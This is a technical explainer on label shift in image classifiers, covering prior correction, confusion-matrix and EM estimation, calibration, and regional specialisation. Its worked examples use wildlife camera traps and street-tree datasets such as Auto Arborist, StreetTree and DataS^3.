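Suppose a city trained its classifier on street trees that were 60% maple, 30% ash and 10% elm, and a second city's trees are 20% maple, 30% ash and 50% elm. The ratios of the second city's frequencies to the first's are 1/3, 1 and 5. For a photograph of a bare winter crown, the classifier gives probabilities of 70% for maple, 20% for ash and 10% for elm. Multiplying these by the ratios and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 25%, 21% and 54%, so the most probable label changes from maple to elm.

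The correction needs no retraining. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained the classifier with the ratios as importance weights, but such weights can lose their effect in large networks.

### Estimating the new frequencies from known error rates

A team rarely knows the class frequencies at a new site, and finding them out may be the purpose of the survey. Counting the classifier's labels is not enough, because some of them are wrong, but the team can estimate the true frequencies from the counts if it knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake.

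Take a classifier with two classes, badger (A) and fox (B). On held-out labelled pictures, it recognises 90% of badgers and mislabels 20% of foxes as badgers. At a new site, it labels 34% of the pictures "badger". If π is the true share of badgers, then

$$0.34 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{0.34 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 0.2$$

Of 1,000 pictures, 200 show badgers and 800 show foxes. The classifier labels 180 of the badgers and 160 of the foxes "badger", for a total of 340. A team that counted these labels would overestimate the number of badger pictures by 70%.

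With more classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix C, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class j that the classifier labels as class i. If $s_i$ is the share of label i among the predictions at the new site, then

$$s_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

There is one equation for each class, so the team can solve for the true shares by inverting the matrix. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) already described this as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true shares as the number of images grows, even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

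The proof has three conditions. Each class must look the same at the new site as in the training data, or the error rates change. Every class at the new site must occur in the training data. The matrix must be invertible, which rules out a classifier that cannot distinguish some of its classes. If our classifier labelled 20% of badgers and 20% of foxes "badger", the denominator would be zero, and the count of "badger" labels would be the same whatever the true shares were.

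A weak classifier can meet the last condition and still give a poor estimate. With 1,000 independent pictures, the 34% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for the estimated share of badgers. If the classifier instead labelled 60% of badgers and 40% of foxes "badger", the divisor would be 0.2 and the standard error about 8 points. Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. If only 15% of the labels were "badger", the formula would give −7%. Lipton and colleagues' method replaces negative estimates with zero.

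Long-tailed labels make this harder. If the team has only a dozen badger pictures and holds out three of them, its estimate of badger recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the classifier never predicts a species, the matrix has a row of zeros and cannot be inverted. Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels can sometimes avoid this, because the classifier can give a species some probability without ever ranking it first.

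### Estimating them by expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general way to fit a model when some of the data is missing, in this case the labels of the new pictures. The method uses each class's share of the training data as the first estimate of its share of the new pictures. It corrects the probabilities for each new picture using the formula with $r_y$, then averages the corrected probabilities for each class to get a new estimate of its share. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

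Suppose that badgers and foxes were equally common in training. In that setting, 82% of the pictures that the classifier labels "badger" show badgers, as do 11% of those it labels "fox". Suppose the classifier gives exactly these probabilities. At the new site, the average probability of a badger is

$$0.34 \times 0.82 + 0.66 \times 0.11 \approx 0.35$$

Correcting each picture's probability for a badger share of 35% lowers the average to 28%, and the next round lowers it to 25%. The estimates settle at 20%, matching the confusion matrix estimate. A picture that originally had a 60% probability of showing a badger now has a 27% probability.

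This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose an overconfident classifier assigned the same labels but gave "badger" a probability of 99% on pictures it labelled "badger" and 1% on the rest. EM would then settle at about 34%, because these probabilities imply that almost every label is correct. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, proved that EM approaches the true shares if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from its probabilities, is invertible. The calibration has to hold for the whole list of class probabilities at once, so checking each class separately is not enough.

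Neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated, so a team first needs held-out labelled images to correct the network's probabilities. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found that temperature scaling often left the average probability of some classes too high or too low. They added a constant for each class, fitted on the same held-out images. With that change, EM outperformed confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and images of the retina.

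Alexandari and colleagues also changed how EM gets the old priors. Suppose that half of the held-out pictures show badgers but the classifier gives badgers an average probability of 55%. If EM uses 50% as the old prior, it will report more badgers at a new site even when nothing has changed. Using the average prediction, 55%, avoids this error.

Garg and colleagues attribute EM's advantage over the confusion-matrix method to information that the matrix discards. The matrix uses only final labels, so it treats a picture with a 51% probability of showing a badger the same as one with a 99% probability. In their experiments, EM's mean squared error was between a tenth and a half of the matrix method's, depending on the size of the shift.

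Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of medical records. They trained small networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20%. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Data | Estimated share, EM | Estimated share, matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, matrix | Accuracy, true priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
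| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 79.1 |

Even a rough estimate of the shares brought most of the possible gain in accuracy. The gain was small for breast cancer, where the uncorrected network already made few mistakes. On artificial data with no shift, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first testing whether the frequencies have changed. In an earlier paper, Latinne (2001) reports a 5.8% gain in accuracy from the EM correction on a task closer to field use, labelling maps from remote sensing data.

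Newer methods try to relax EM's requirements. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) starts with the pictures the classifier is most confident about, then works through the rest one at a time, updating the class shares after each. It uses only the most probable label for each picture, so the probabilities of the other labels need not be accurate. It beat EM on two standard ten-class collections of small images.

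Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, tested their method on larger collections with long-tailed labels. They trained on one long-tailed distribution, then shuffled which classes were common before testing. Their method adds a prior assumption about plausible class shares, which keeps the estimates from following the new data too closely. It reduced the error in the estimated shares by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods, and a version that updates after every image reduced it by up to 12%. They created the shift by choosing how many test images to take from each class, so the appearance of the classes did not change, though it could at a new camera site.

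Calibration is also a practical obstacle in camera-trap work. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* that the confidence scores of AI models are generally not calibrated probabilities, and that converting them requires manually labelled images. In their study, a network scored the body condition of deer in 104,464 pictures in about 40 minutes, which would have taken people more than five months. Calibration requires far less manual labelling than scoring every picture by hand, but a calibration fitted at old sites may not hold at a new one.

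### When appearance has changed too

Neither method can distinguish a change in class frequencies from a change in how well the classifier recognises each class. Suppose that badgers again make up 20% of the pictures at the new site, but frost makes them harder to see and the classifier recognises only 60% of them. It still mislabels 20% of foxes. The share of "badger" labels is then

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.28$$

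The team doesn't know about the lower recall, so it estimates the share of badgers as (0.28 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 11%. Correcting the predictions with this estimate makes the classifier even less likely to predict "badger" at a site where it already misses 40% of badgers. Suppose frost instead made foxes look more like badgers, so that the classifier mislabelled 40% of foxes but still recognised 90% of badgers. Half of the labels would then be "badger", and the estimate would be 43%.

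Both wrong answers look plausible. The matrix method has as many equations as unknowns, so it nearly always finds an exact solution, and the team sees no discrepancy that would reveal the error. Labelling a random sample from the new site is a safer check. With 200 independent pictures, the team could estimate a 20% share to within about 3 points either way (one standard error) without assuming anything about appearance.

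The correction itself also needs another factor. If we drop the assumption that $P(x|y)$ is unchanged, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* does in its analysis of logit adjustment, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_{deploy}(y|x) \propto P_{train}(y|x)\,\frac{P_{deploy}(y)}{P_{train}(y)} \cdot \frac{P_{deploy}(x|y)}{P_{train}(x|y)}$$

The last ratio can be different for every picture, so adjusting the class priors cannot account for it.

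Dividing each class into subclasses can make the problem manageable. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that only the proportions of the subclasses change, and estimates the new proportions from unlabelled data. If the training set has both leafy and bare maples, the method can adapt to a northern city with more bare maples by updating their proportions. This is subpopulation shift within a class. The method cannot make this adjustment if every maple in the training set had leaves, because there is no subclass for bare maples.

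### Species lists and geographic priors

A team can also supply the new priors by hand. According to Reuss and colleagues, Kluger and colleagues used crop statistics to reweight a classifier's probabilities for a new region. For street trees, a planting record or the census of a neighbouring city could serve the same purpose. Such a geographic prior gives each class a probability that depends on location and sometimes season.

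These figures have to describe how often each class appears in the pictures, which can differ from how common it is in the wild. A wildlife survey may find equal numbers of deer and badgers, but if deer linger in front of the camera, they will appear in more frames. Applying the prior can also count the same evidence twice. If a classifier has learned to associate desert backgrounds with desert species, a list of desert species adds less new information than the formula assumes.

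A local species list is a cruder prior. It sets the share of every species not on the list to zero and usually leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. This removes absurd answers, such as a kangaroo in Scotland, with almost no effort. The danger is that the correction formula then gives an unlisted species a probability of zero on every picture, however clear the picture is.

Suppose that raccoon dogs, an invasive species in much of Europe, reach a valley whose species list omits them. On a sharp picture of one, the classifier gives raccoon dog 99%, badger 0.8% and fox 0.2%. Applying the list removes the 99% and rescales the rest, so the team sees a fairly confident prediction of badger at 80%, with fox at 20%. If the team builds next year's list from these labels, that list will omit raccoon dogs too.

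EM cannot repair the omission either. If it starts with a share of zero for raccoon dogs, every corrected probability for that species is zero, and so is their average, which EM uses as the new share. A small positive prior avoids this. If the team sets the share of raccoon dogs to a fiftieth of their share in training and leaves the other ratios at 1, the same picture gets a 66% probability of raccoon dog. The probability for a blurred picture would drop from 30% to below 1%, so the prior still suppresses most false alarms. The team could also keep the uncorrected scores and have a person check any picture on which an unlisted species scored highly.

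None of these methods lets the classifier identify a species that is missing from its training classes. If such a species arrives at a site, the classifier will always label it as another species.

### Street trees in 23 cities

The Auto Arborist study shows label shift and appearance shift together. Beery and colleagues attribute label shift to climate and city size. Palms are common in Southern California and rarer in Canada. The dataset has 202 genera in Los Angeles and 126 in Santa Monica, which is much smaller. Appearance shift comes from differences in background, weather, the season in which the trees lose their leaves, and perhaps soil.

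The researchers measured the L1 distance between the genus frequencies of every pair of cities. Neighbouring cities such as Denver and Boulder had much in common, while some distant pairs hardly overlapped. Even cities of similar size and location usually each had some genera that the other lacked. When a network trained on one city was applied to another, some genera were always missing from its training data. Correcting the class priors cannot help with those genera, because the correction divides by the old prior, which is zero.

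Beery and colleagues then trained a separate network on each city's training area and tested it on every city's test area. Good results clustered within regions. For example, networks trained in Seattle, Vancouver or nearby Surrey tended to do well in the other two. Small cities usually made poor training sets, and so did San Francisco, with about 155,000 trees. New York, with 560,000, did well on average, but no single city was the best training set for all the others. In the paper's supplementary analysis, accuracy fell as the L1 distance grew, and a network needed fewer training images to reach a given accuracy when the training and test cities had similar genus frequencies.

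Part of that relationship follows from label shift, because a distant city has more trees from genera that were rare or absent in the training data. To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at genera that were frequent in the training city and present in the test city. For the three training cities they plotted, class-averaged recall on these genera still tended to fall as the L1 distance grew, and a network trained in Buffalo performed poorly almost everywhere.

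Label shift alone cannot produce this result, because a network's recall for a genus does not depend on how common that genus is in the test city. The images must have changed too. Cities with different genus frequencies often have different climates, so their trees and streets also look different. The mix of species within a genus may also differ. If one city plants mostly red maples and another mostly Norway maples, the genus looks different even though each species looks the same in both cities. The averages also cover a somewhat different set of genera for each test city, which could account for part of the fall. Correcting the priors would therefore probably recover only part of the loss for most of these city pairs.

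With one street-level photograph per tree, class-averaged recall rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points, to 46.1%, when the training set grew from the test city alone to all the training cities. Training on the test city's region gave 18.3 of those points, and for some cities it worked as well as the full set or slightly better. Performance also improved in cities left out of the regional and full sets. These comparisons change the number of images, the variety of streets and the number of genera together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

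Adding more views of the same tree helped less. Three street-level photographs raised the average to 49.0%, and adding an aerial image raised it to 49.2%. Letting the network weight the aerial image differently in each region raised the average to 50.0%. Aerial images alone gave 18.7%.

Performance differed widely between cities, which the averages don't show. The best model was 93.3% accurate in Vancouver, with a class-averaged recall of 67.5%. In Los Angeles the figures were 76.2% and 32.6%, and in Kitchener, Ontario, 34.0% and 17.9%. Recall on rare genera, those with fewer than 100 examples, was 0.0% in every city. Most of these genera had fewer than 10 examples.

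### A trial of logit adjustment on the trees

Beery and colleagues tried to improve recall on the less common genera with the logit-adjusted loss. They trained on the western region and added a constant c to every genus count to keep the correction for very rare genera from becoming extreme. For two genera with 20,000 and 100 images, setting c to 1,000 lowers the ratio of the counts from 200 to about 19 (21,000/1,100). A very large c makes the counts nearly equal and removes the correction. The table shows recall in percent, averaged over the region's eight cities. Frequent genera have at least 20,000 examples, and common ones between 100 and 20,000.

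| Constant c | Frequent | Common | Rare | All genera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 59.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| 100,000 | 60.5 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 54.3 | 43.9 | 0.0 | 42.8 |
| 1,000 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 0.6 | 43.1 |
| 100 | 36.5 | 45.1 | 6.9 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 9.2 |

The best overall setting, c = 1,000, raised recall by 6.32 points on common genera but lowered it by 9.48 points on frequent genera. Class-averaged recall rose by only about 1.5 points, and the researchers did not consider the result a clear improvement.

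With c at 10, the network recognised 17.9% of rare trees, so it had evidently learned something about them, but recall on frequent genera fell to 12.5%. Class-averaged recall was by far the lowest with c at 1, a nearly full correction that in theory should give the highest. The scores for genera with only a few examples were probably too unreliable for a correction of that size.

The formula printed with these results appears to have the wrong sign. Menon and colleagues add log π to each logit during training, where π is the frequency of the class. Beery and colleagues print the same loss but define π as

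$$\pi_y = \frac{1}{\text{count}(y) + c}$$

With this definition, the loss adds −log(count + c) to each logit during training. To compensate, the network would have to raise its logits for more frequent genera by log(count + c), on top of the advantage they already get from their frequency. Without the added term at prediction time, the network would favour these genera even more than an ordinary network does. The results were the opposite, as frequent genera lost recall and common ones gained it. This fits Menon and colleagues' original method, with π proportional to count + c, so the inverse is most likely a misprint. Anyone who reimplements the trial should use the original sign.

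The trial aimed at equal frequencies for all genera, which addressed the long tail. It does not show how much correcting towards each city's own genus frequencies would help.

### StreetTree and the limits of a worldwide test

*StreetTree* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that covers far more places and labels trees by species. It contains 12.2 million street-level images of about 3.4 million trees from 8,363 species in 133 countries. The team fine-tuned several foundation models on the images, and BioCLIP, which was pre-trained on pictures of living things, performed best.

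The test set has 30 species from each of three frequency groups. Frequent species are the top 15% by number of images, common species are the next 15%, and rare species are the remaining 70%. The table shows the accuracy of the fine-tuned BioCLIP in percent.

| Species group | Test images per species | Correct species | Correct species among five guesses | Correct genus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 500 | 30.3 | 52.1 | 37.7 |
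| Common | 100 | 27.2 | 46.0 | 31.0 |
| Rare | 20 | 20.6 | 41.8 | 28.3 |

Li and colleagues consider this accuracy too low for practical use, and add that even experts would struggle to name some species from a single street photograph. Accuracy differs by only about 10 points between frequent and rare species, so most of the difficulty affects common trees too. More training images helped considerably, since with a tenth of the data, accuracy was 16.1% on frequent species and 6.2% on rare ones.

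StreetTree's 20.6% on rare species is not directly comparable with the zero recall on rare genera in Auto Arborist. StreetTree's rare group includes every species outside the top 30%. A species needed at least 20 images to supply its share of the test set, while most of Auto Arborist's rare genera had fewer than 10.

StreetTree's test also doesn't measure label shift between places. The researchers made sure no tree appeared in both the training and test sets, but they did not hold out whole cities or countries, and the test images have nearly the same geographic spread as the training images. A city would need to test a worldwide model on its own trees to find out how well the model classifies the local mix of species.

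## Training a model for one region or site

Specialisation means training a model, selecting its training data or adapting it so that it does well in one deployment, even if it then does worse elsewhere. A city mapping its own trees, for example, does not directly benefit if its classifier also works on another continent.

### The argument for specialising

One reason to train a model for a single region or site is that the team knows in advance where it will use the model. A camera stays in one place for months and a street tree does not move, so pictures from that location often exist before training begins.

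Training a model for one site also assumes that the team does not need the model to be accurate elsewhere. This is usually true, but a national survey that compares animal counts between parks is an exception. If each park has its own model, a difference in counts may come from differences in the models' errors.

The premise that irrelevant training images can make a classifier less accurate at the deployment site is contested. Such images can skew the class frequencies. For example, a training set with many gazelles biases the network towards predicting gazelles, but prior correction can remove that bias without discarding any images. It is harder to correct for similar images that need different labels in different places. A blurred animal on grass may be a coyote in one valley and a bobcat in the next. Cities also follow different labelling rules, and Beery and colleagues point out that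 ecologists have no agreed definition that separates trees from bushes. Finally, a small or briefly trained network may lose accuracy at one place by fitting others, where a larger network could learn each place separately.

Against this, a specialised training set has less variety and fewer examples of rare classes. A simple calculation shows when the extra data are worth having. Suppose a team wants to estimate the average brightness of badgers in its own pictures. It has n local pictures and m from elsewhere. Brightness varies between pictures with standard deviation σ, and the average elsewhere differs from the local one by δ. The expected squared errors of the two possible estimates are

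$$\text{local only: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 \delta^2$$

Pooling reduces the random error but adds a bias. It gives the smaller total error when

$$\delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If σ is 20 and the outside collection is very large, a team with 16 local pictures should pool them with the outside ones as long as the local and outside averages differ by less than 5. With 1,600 local pictures, the limit drops to 0.5. A team with thousands of local deer pictures but few of badgers might therefore do better without the outside deer pictures, yet still need every outside badger picture. The calculation overstates the harm of pooling for a flexible network, which can learn separate values for separate places if the pictures show where they were taken.

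### Four ways to specialise

A team can train on only the most relevant images in a large collection, such as those from nearby cameras. This is importance weighting with weights of 0 and 1. It can correct label shift, subpopulation shift and covariate shift if the collection contains images like those in the deployment. Unlike weights in the loss, selection should keep its effect in a deep network, as Byrd and Lipton found. But it cannot add backgrounds that the collection lacks, and it usually leaves even fewer examples of rare classes.

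Removing classes that do not occur locally corrects only the most extreme label shift, where a class's frequency falls to zero. Restricting a trained classifier to a list of local species has much the same effect, and the team can change the list when a new species arrives. Removing the classes before training also means the network does not have to learn irrelevant distinctions, but it discards images that might have helped it learn useful general features.

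Regional fine-tuning takes a broadly trained model and trains it further on images from one region. This can reduce errors caused by appearance shift between regions, and it can add species or finer distinctions that the original model lacks. The earlier training supplies some of the variety missing from the regional images, which should help with rare classes. A new site within the region can still look different from all the sites in the regional collection.

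A model trained only on labels from one region or site matches the conditions there most closely, including cases where the correct label depends on the location. It also suffers most from the long tail, because a species that has visited the site twice can appear only in pictures from those two visits. The model usually still starts from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, so only the wildlife or tree images used to train it are purely local.

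### Choosing a training set from a larger pool

*DataS^3*, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well these choices work. It gives each method a large training pool D and a small sample of images from the deployment, called a query set. The method must choose the part S of the pool that produces the best classifier for the deployment:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D} E_{deploy}\big[\ell(f_S(x), y)\big]$$

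Here $f_S$ is the classifier trained on $S$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The whole pool is one of the possible choices, so the best subset always does at least as well as the whole pool. The value of choosing a subset depends on how much better the best one is, and on whether a team could find it without already knowing the answers.

The benchmark has five datasets: iWildCam; Auto Arborist; GeoDE, which contains photographs of household and street objects from six world regions; underwater videos in which a detector must find fish; and driving footage in which a network must predict the steering angle. Each dataset has four deployments. The iWildCam deployments are groups of test cameras that lie close together, and the Auto Arborist deployments are Surrey, Calgary, Los Angeles and Washington.

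Some of the selection methods need no labels from the deployment. One keeps pool images whose features closely resemble those of the query images. Another sorts the pool into 1,000 clusters and keeps the clusters nearest to the query images. With labels, a team can keep only the local classes, or sample the pool so that its class frequencies match the local ones. Other subsets, called "expert" subsets, are based on the locations and species lists. For iWildCam cameras missing from the pool, for example, the expert subset includes pictures from cameras within 500 kilometres and leaves out the absent species.

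The researchers then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each subset. For comparison, they trained one network on the whole pool and another on the labelled query set alone, which had about 300 images for iWildCam and 1,500 for trees. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Deployment | Query set alone | Whole pool | Expert subset | Similar images, no labels | Local classes only | Local class frequencies |
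|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam 1 | 70 | 66 | 65 | 56 | 74 | 74 |
| iWildCam 2 | 78 | 34 | 35 | 44 | 35 | 49 |
| iWildCam 3 | 44 | 72 | 75 | 54 | 72 | 75 |
| iWildCam 4 | 46 | 66 | 67 | 60 | 69 | 74 |
| Surrey | 16 | 35 | 86 | 38 | 67 | 74 |
| Calgary | 20 | 48 | 86 | 11 | 65 | 56 |
| Los Angeles | 12 | 16 | 38 | 16 | 16 | 23 |
| Washington | 12 | 14 | 39 | 10 | 10 | 23 |

Expert subsets more than doubled accuracy in three of the four cities and nearly doubled it in Calgary, using a small part of the pool. They made little difference for camera traps. The researchers reported a maximum iWildCam gain of 11.9 points, but their results show gains of at most 3 points and a small loss at the first deployment. The project's website repeats the maximum gain of 51.3 points, which comes from Surrey, and gives no separate figure for iWildCam.

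Gains elsewhere were mostly modest. On GeoDE, expert subsets raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points using about a twentieth of the pool. For steering, they reduced the error at three of the four deployments but more than doubled it at the fourth. The steering pool contained only images from the four deployment areas, so none of the discarded images came from an unrelated place.

Selecting training images without using labels was unreliable. On camera-trap and tree images, the two methods did worse than training on the whole pool in 11 of 16 comparisons. In Calgary, choosing similar images lowered accuracy from 48% to 11%. One likely reason is that street photographs of different trees can look alike because of the light, the buildings or the parked cars.

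Matching the local class frequencies worked better than using the whole pool at all eight deployments. Zhu, Hulkund and Beery built on this idea in *Exploration into gradient-based coreset methods for targeted subset selection*. They started with gradient matching, which chooses a small set of images that would change a network in nearly the same way as a larger set. They then divided the number of images to keep among the classes according to the deployment's frequencies. Their method did best at most *DataS^3* deployments and was up to 18 times faster than leading gradient-matching methods.

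If much of the gain from training on one region or site comes from matching its class frequencies, label shift probably causes much of the problem. A team could then train on the whole pool, keeping every image of a rare species, and afterwards correct the model's predictions for the local class priors. None of the methods in the benchmark does this, so its results cannot show whether discarding images works better than correcting the predictions.

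### When 300 local pictures beat 130,000 others

At the second iWildCam deployment, a model trained on 302 local pictures reached 78% accuracy, compared with 34% for one trained on a pool of about 130,000. The other deployments show when it would be a mistake for a team to label a few hundred of its own pictures and ignore those from elsewhere.

The second deployment has 15 labels, including "empty", and nine cameras, so the query set has about 34 pictures per camera. The first has 14 species and 15 cameras, with about 20 pictures per camera, and its query set also did slightly better than the pool. The third and fourth have 51 and 26 cameras, with at least 30 labels each. Their query sets have only about 6 and 12 pictures per camera, and accuracy was 20 to 28 points lower than with the pool. Four deployments are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what we'd expect if a small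 local sample works only where it covers most of the backgrounds and species.

The query and test pictures also come from the same cameras. Although the researchers kept each burst together, the network could still learn each camera's background and usual visitors. This is useful if the team keeps those nine cameras in place, but the 78% does not predict accuracy at a new camera.

The query sets are also better than those a real team could easily collect, because the researchers drew them so that every class in the deployment had at least two images. A team might have to check thousands of images to find two of a rare species.

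A simpler classifier might need fewer local pictures. The researchers also trained logistic regression on the unchanged features of a vision transformer. With this method, training on the query sets gave higher accuracy than training on the whole pool at all four iWildCam deployments, by between 16 and 35 points. These figures need checking because, in the same set of results, the whole-pool errors for the steering task match the whole-pool accuracies for iWildCam almost digit for digit, which suggests a copying mistake.

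### Do trees from other cities do harm?

*DataS^3* concludes that irrelevant data harm performance. Its example from iWildCam is Thomson's gazelles, which are common in the pool and, according to the paper, occur only at the second deployment. But the paper's species list for that deployment includes no gazelle, and expert subsets helped the second deployment as much as the fourth. The case for harm therefore depends mainly on the tree results, where the differences are much larger.

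However, an earlier model that Beery and colleagues trained on all the cities' training sets did at least about as well on the same trees. It reached 82% accuracy in Surrey and 89% in Calgary, similar to the models trained on the expert subsets. In Los Angeles and Washington, it reached 76% and 77%, about twice the accuracy of the models trained on the expert subsets.

All these figures are plain accuracy, so a difference between measures does not explain the conflict. The training methods differ in many other ways:

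| | Auto Arborist, 2022 | *DataS^3*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 |
| Training data | Training areas of 20 cities | Pool of about 781,000 images |
| Views | Up to three street photographs and an aerial image, combined | Each image classified by itself |
| Augmentation | Flips and slight cropping | None |
| Training | Six passes through the data | Several batch sizes and learning rates |

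Combining views is probably not the main reason, because it added only about four points to class-averaged recall in the earlier study. Image detail could matter more. Beery and colleagues used street photographs at 1,152 by 768 pixels, enough to show leaf shape and bark texture. The type of view could also matter, since *DataS^3* presents the task mainly as an aerial imagery task, and aerial images alone gave poor results in 2022.

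The choice of settings also favoured the subsets. The researchers set aside a tenth of each training subset for validation, so a network trained on the expert subset was checked on images fairly similar to those in the deployment, while the whole-pool network was checked on a mixture from many cities. The best settings for that mixture may not be the best for Surrey.

In Surrey, the best sample with local class frequencies raised accuracy to 74%, from 35% with the whole pool, though it was nine-tenths the size of the pool. Removing a tenth of the images is unlikely to explain that gain, which suggests that irrelevant trees were not the only reason the whole-pool network performed poorly. The sampling may have repeated images of locally common genera, changing the class frequencies far more than the sample's size suggests, or the whole-pool network may have trained badly.

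The network type alone does not explain the low accuracy either. The researchers repeated the tests with a vision transformer, training a small number of added parameters. Expert subsets raised accuracy from 45% to 89% in Surrey and from 49% to 94.5% in Calgary. This makes a chance failure of one ResNet a less likely explanation, but the second test used the same pool and expert subsets.

It is also unclear which cities' trees produced the 86%. According to the paper, the pool has trees from Los Angeles and Washington but none from Surrey or Calgary, and an expert subset contains a city's own trees if the pool has them and trees from the nearest cities otherwise. The subsets for Los Angeles and Washington should therefore contain those cities' own trees, but the paper names San Francisco and San Jose as the sources for Los Angeles, and three other eastern cities as the sources for Washington.

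The researchers may have swapped the two pairs of cities in one description. A similar mistake seems to have happened with GeoDE, where houses are listed as indoor objects and spices as outdoor ones. If the cities were swapped, the networks for Surrey and Calgary learned from local trees, while those for Los Angeles and Washington learned from other cities' trees. That would fit the large difference in accuracy, 86% against 38% and 39%. The Surrey result would then show the value of having many local labels, which a city without a tree census lacks.

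The earlier study is better controlled because it used the same network and training procedure for one city, one region and all cities. Adding cities raised class-averaged recall considerably. The extra cities supply examples of uncommon genera, which affect class-averaged recall far more than accuracy, so accuracy could still have fallen. However, the 82% and 89% figures show that a model trained on all cities can have high accuracy.

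The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a poorly matched pool can ruin one particular training procedure, but weak evidence that adding more trees to the training data harms a well-trained network. A decisive test would use the same procedure for every training set, repeat it from several random starting points, and report both accuracy and class-averaged recall. It would also include a network trained on all the data and then corrected for the city's genus frequencies. Researchers could use StreetTree to run this test far beyond North America, with photographs of trees in different seasons and years.

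The evidence of harm is clearer when a broadly trained classifier is then fine-tuned without images from the deployment region. Santamaria and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on African animals more than halved its accuracy on images from American cameras. This is a reason not to specialise in the wrong region, but it does not show that a model for American cameras, trained on enough American images, would do better without African ones.

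### Fine-tuning an open model for Britain

*DataS^3* does not test training on a broad collection and then fine-tuning on images from the deployment, though wildlife projects often do something close to this. In 2019, Beery and colleagues, whose pipeline trains a classifier for each project, warned that adding a missing species to an existing model took as much expertise as training one from scratch. Openly released models have since made adding a species much easier.

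In the UK study, Fergus started with DeepFaune, a classifier for European animals from a consortium of more than 50 French partners. DeepFaune has one label for all squirrels, but British conservationists need two because the law protects red squirrels and treats grey ones as an invasive species. Fergus replaced the classifier's last layer with a new one for 28 British classes and first trained only that layer, for five passes through the data. In a second stage, Fergus also adjusted the last four of the network's 24 blocks, at a hundredth of the learning rate, so that the network would keep most of what it had learned.

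The training set had 42,719 cropped animals, and MegaDetector supplied the crops in use. Fergus made one version from an older release of DeepFaune and another from release 1.5.0. The comparison also included SpeciesNet, Google's global model, which has more than 2,000 labels and was trained on over 65 million images. The test images came from MammalWeb. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model | Exact species | Labels as coarse as DeepFaune's | Coarse labels, separate contributors |
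|---|---|---|---|
| UK model from older DeepFaune | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| UK model from newer DeepFaune | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0 | 73.4 | 79.1 |

The last column covers the stricter set of 1,850 images. With exact species names, the regional models were about 30 points ahead. With coarser labels, the original DeepFaune did slightly better on the main test set, and the three related models were about equal on the stricter one. Fine-tuning therefore added useful labels but did not noticeably improve recognition of animals that DeepFaune could already identify. Fine-tuning might help more in a region farther away, since DeepFaune was trained on images of animals in nearby France.

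The work needed little data or computing. Fergus repeated the fine-tuning of the older model with random tenths of the training set, which averaged about 150 crops per class. Accuracy with coarse labels was 88.7%, compared with 87.9% using all the crops, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Training on a tenth took 22 minutes on one graphics processor, which used under 4 GB of memory and about 0.06 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Training on the full set took 44 minutes.

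These numbers leave out the cost of the earlier training, which other organisations had paid for. They also don't show that a team needs only a tenth of the cameras, because Fergus drew the smaller sets at random within each class, so they still included pictures from many sites. The result suggests that more pictures from the same sites add little, as in the Caltech experiment, and that a team should spend its labelling time on pictures from new sites.

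### Three African regions that the model had not seen

Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested a similar model for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. The model combines MegaDetector with a pre-trained classifier that Fergus fine-tuned on 52,292 regional images. The 31,131 test images came from three projects that had contributed no training images, in Kenyan savanna, Namibian desert and Malawian woodland. Accuracy was 90.1% overall and varied only from 89.4% to 91.3% between the three places.

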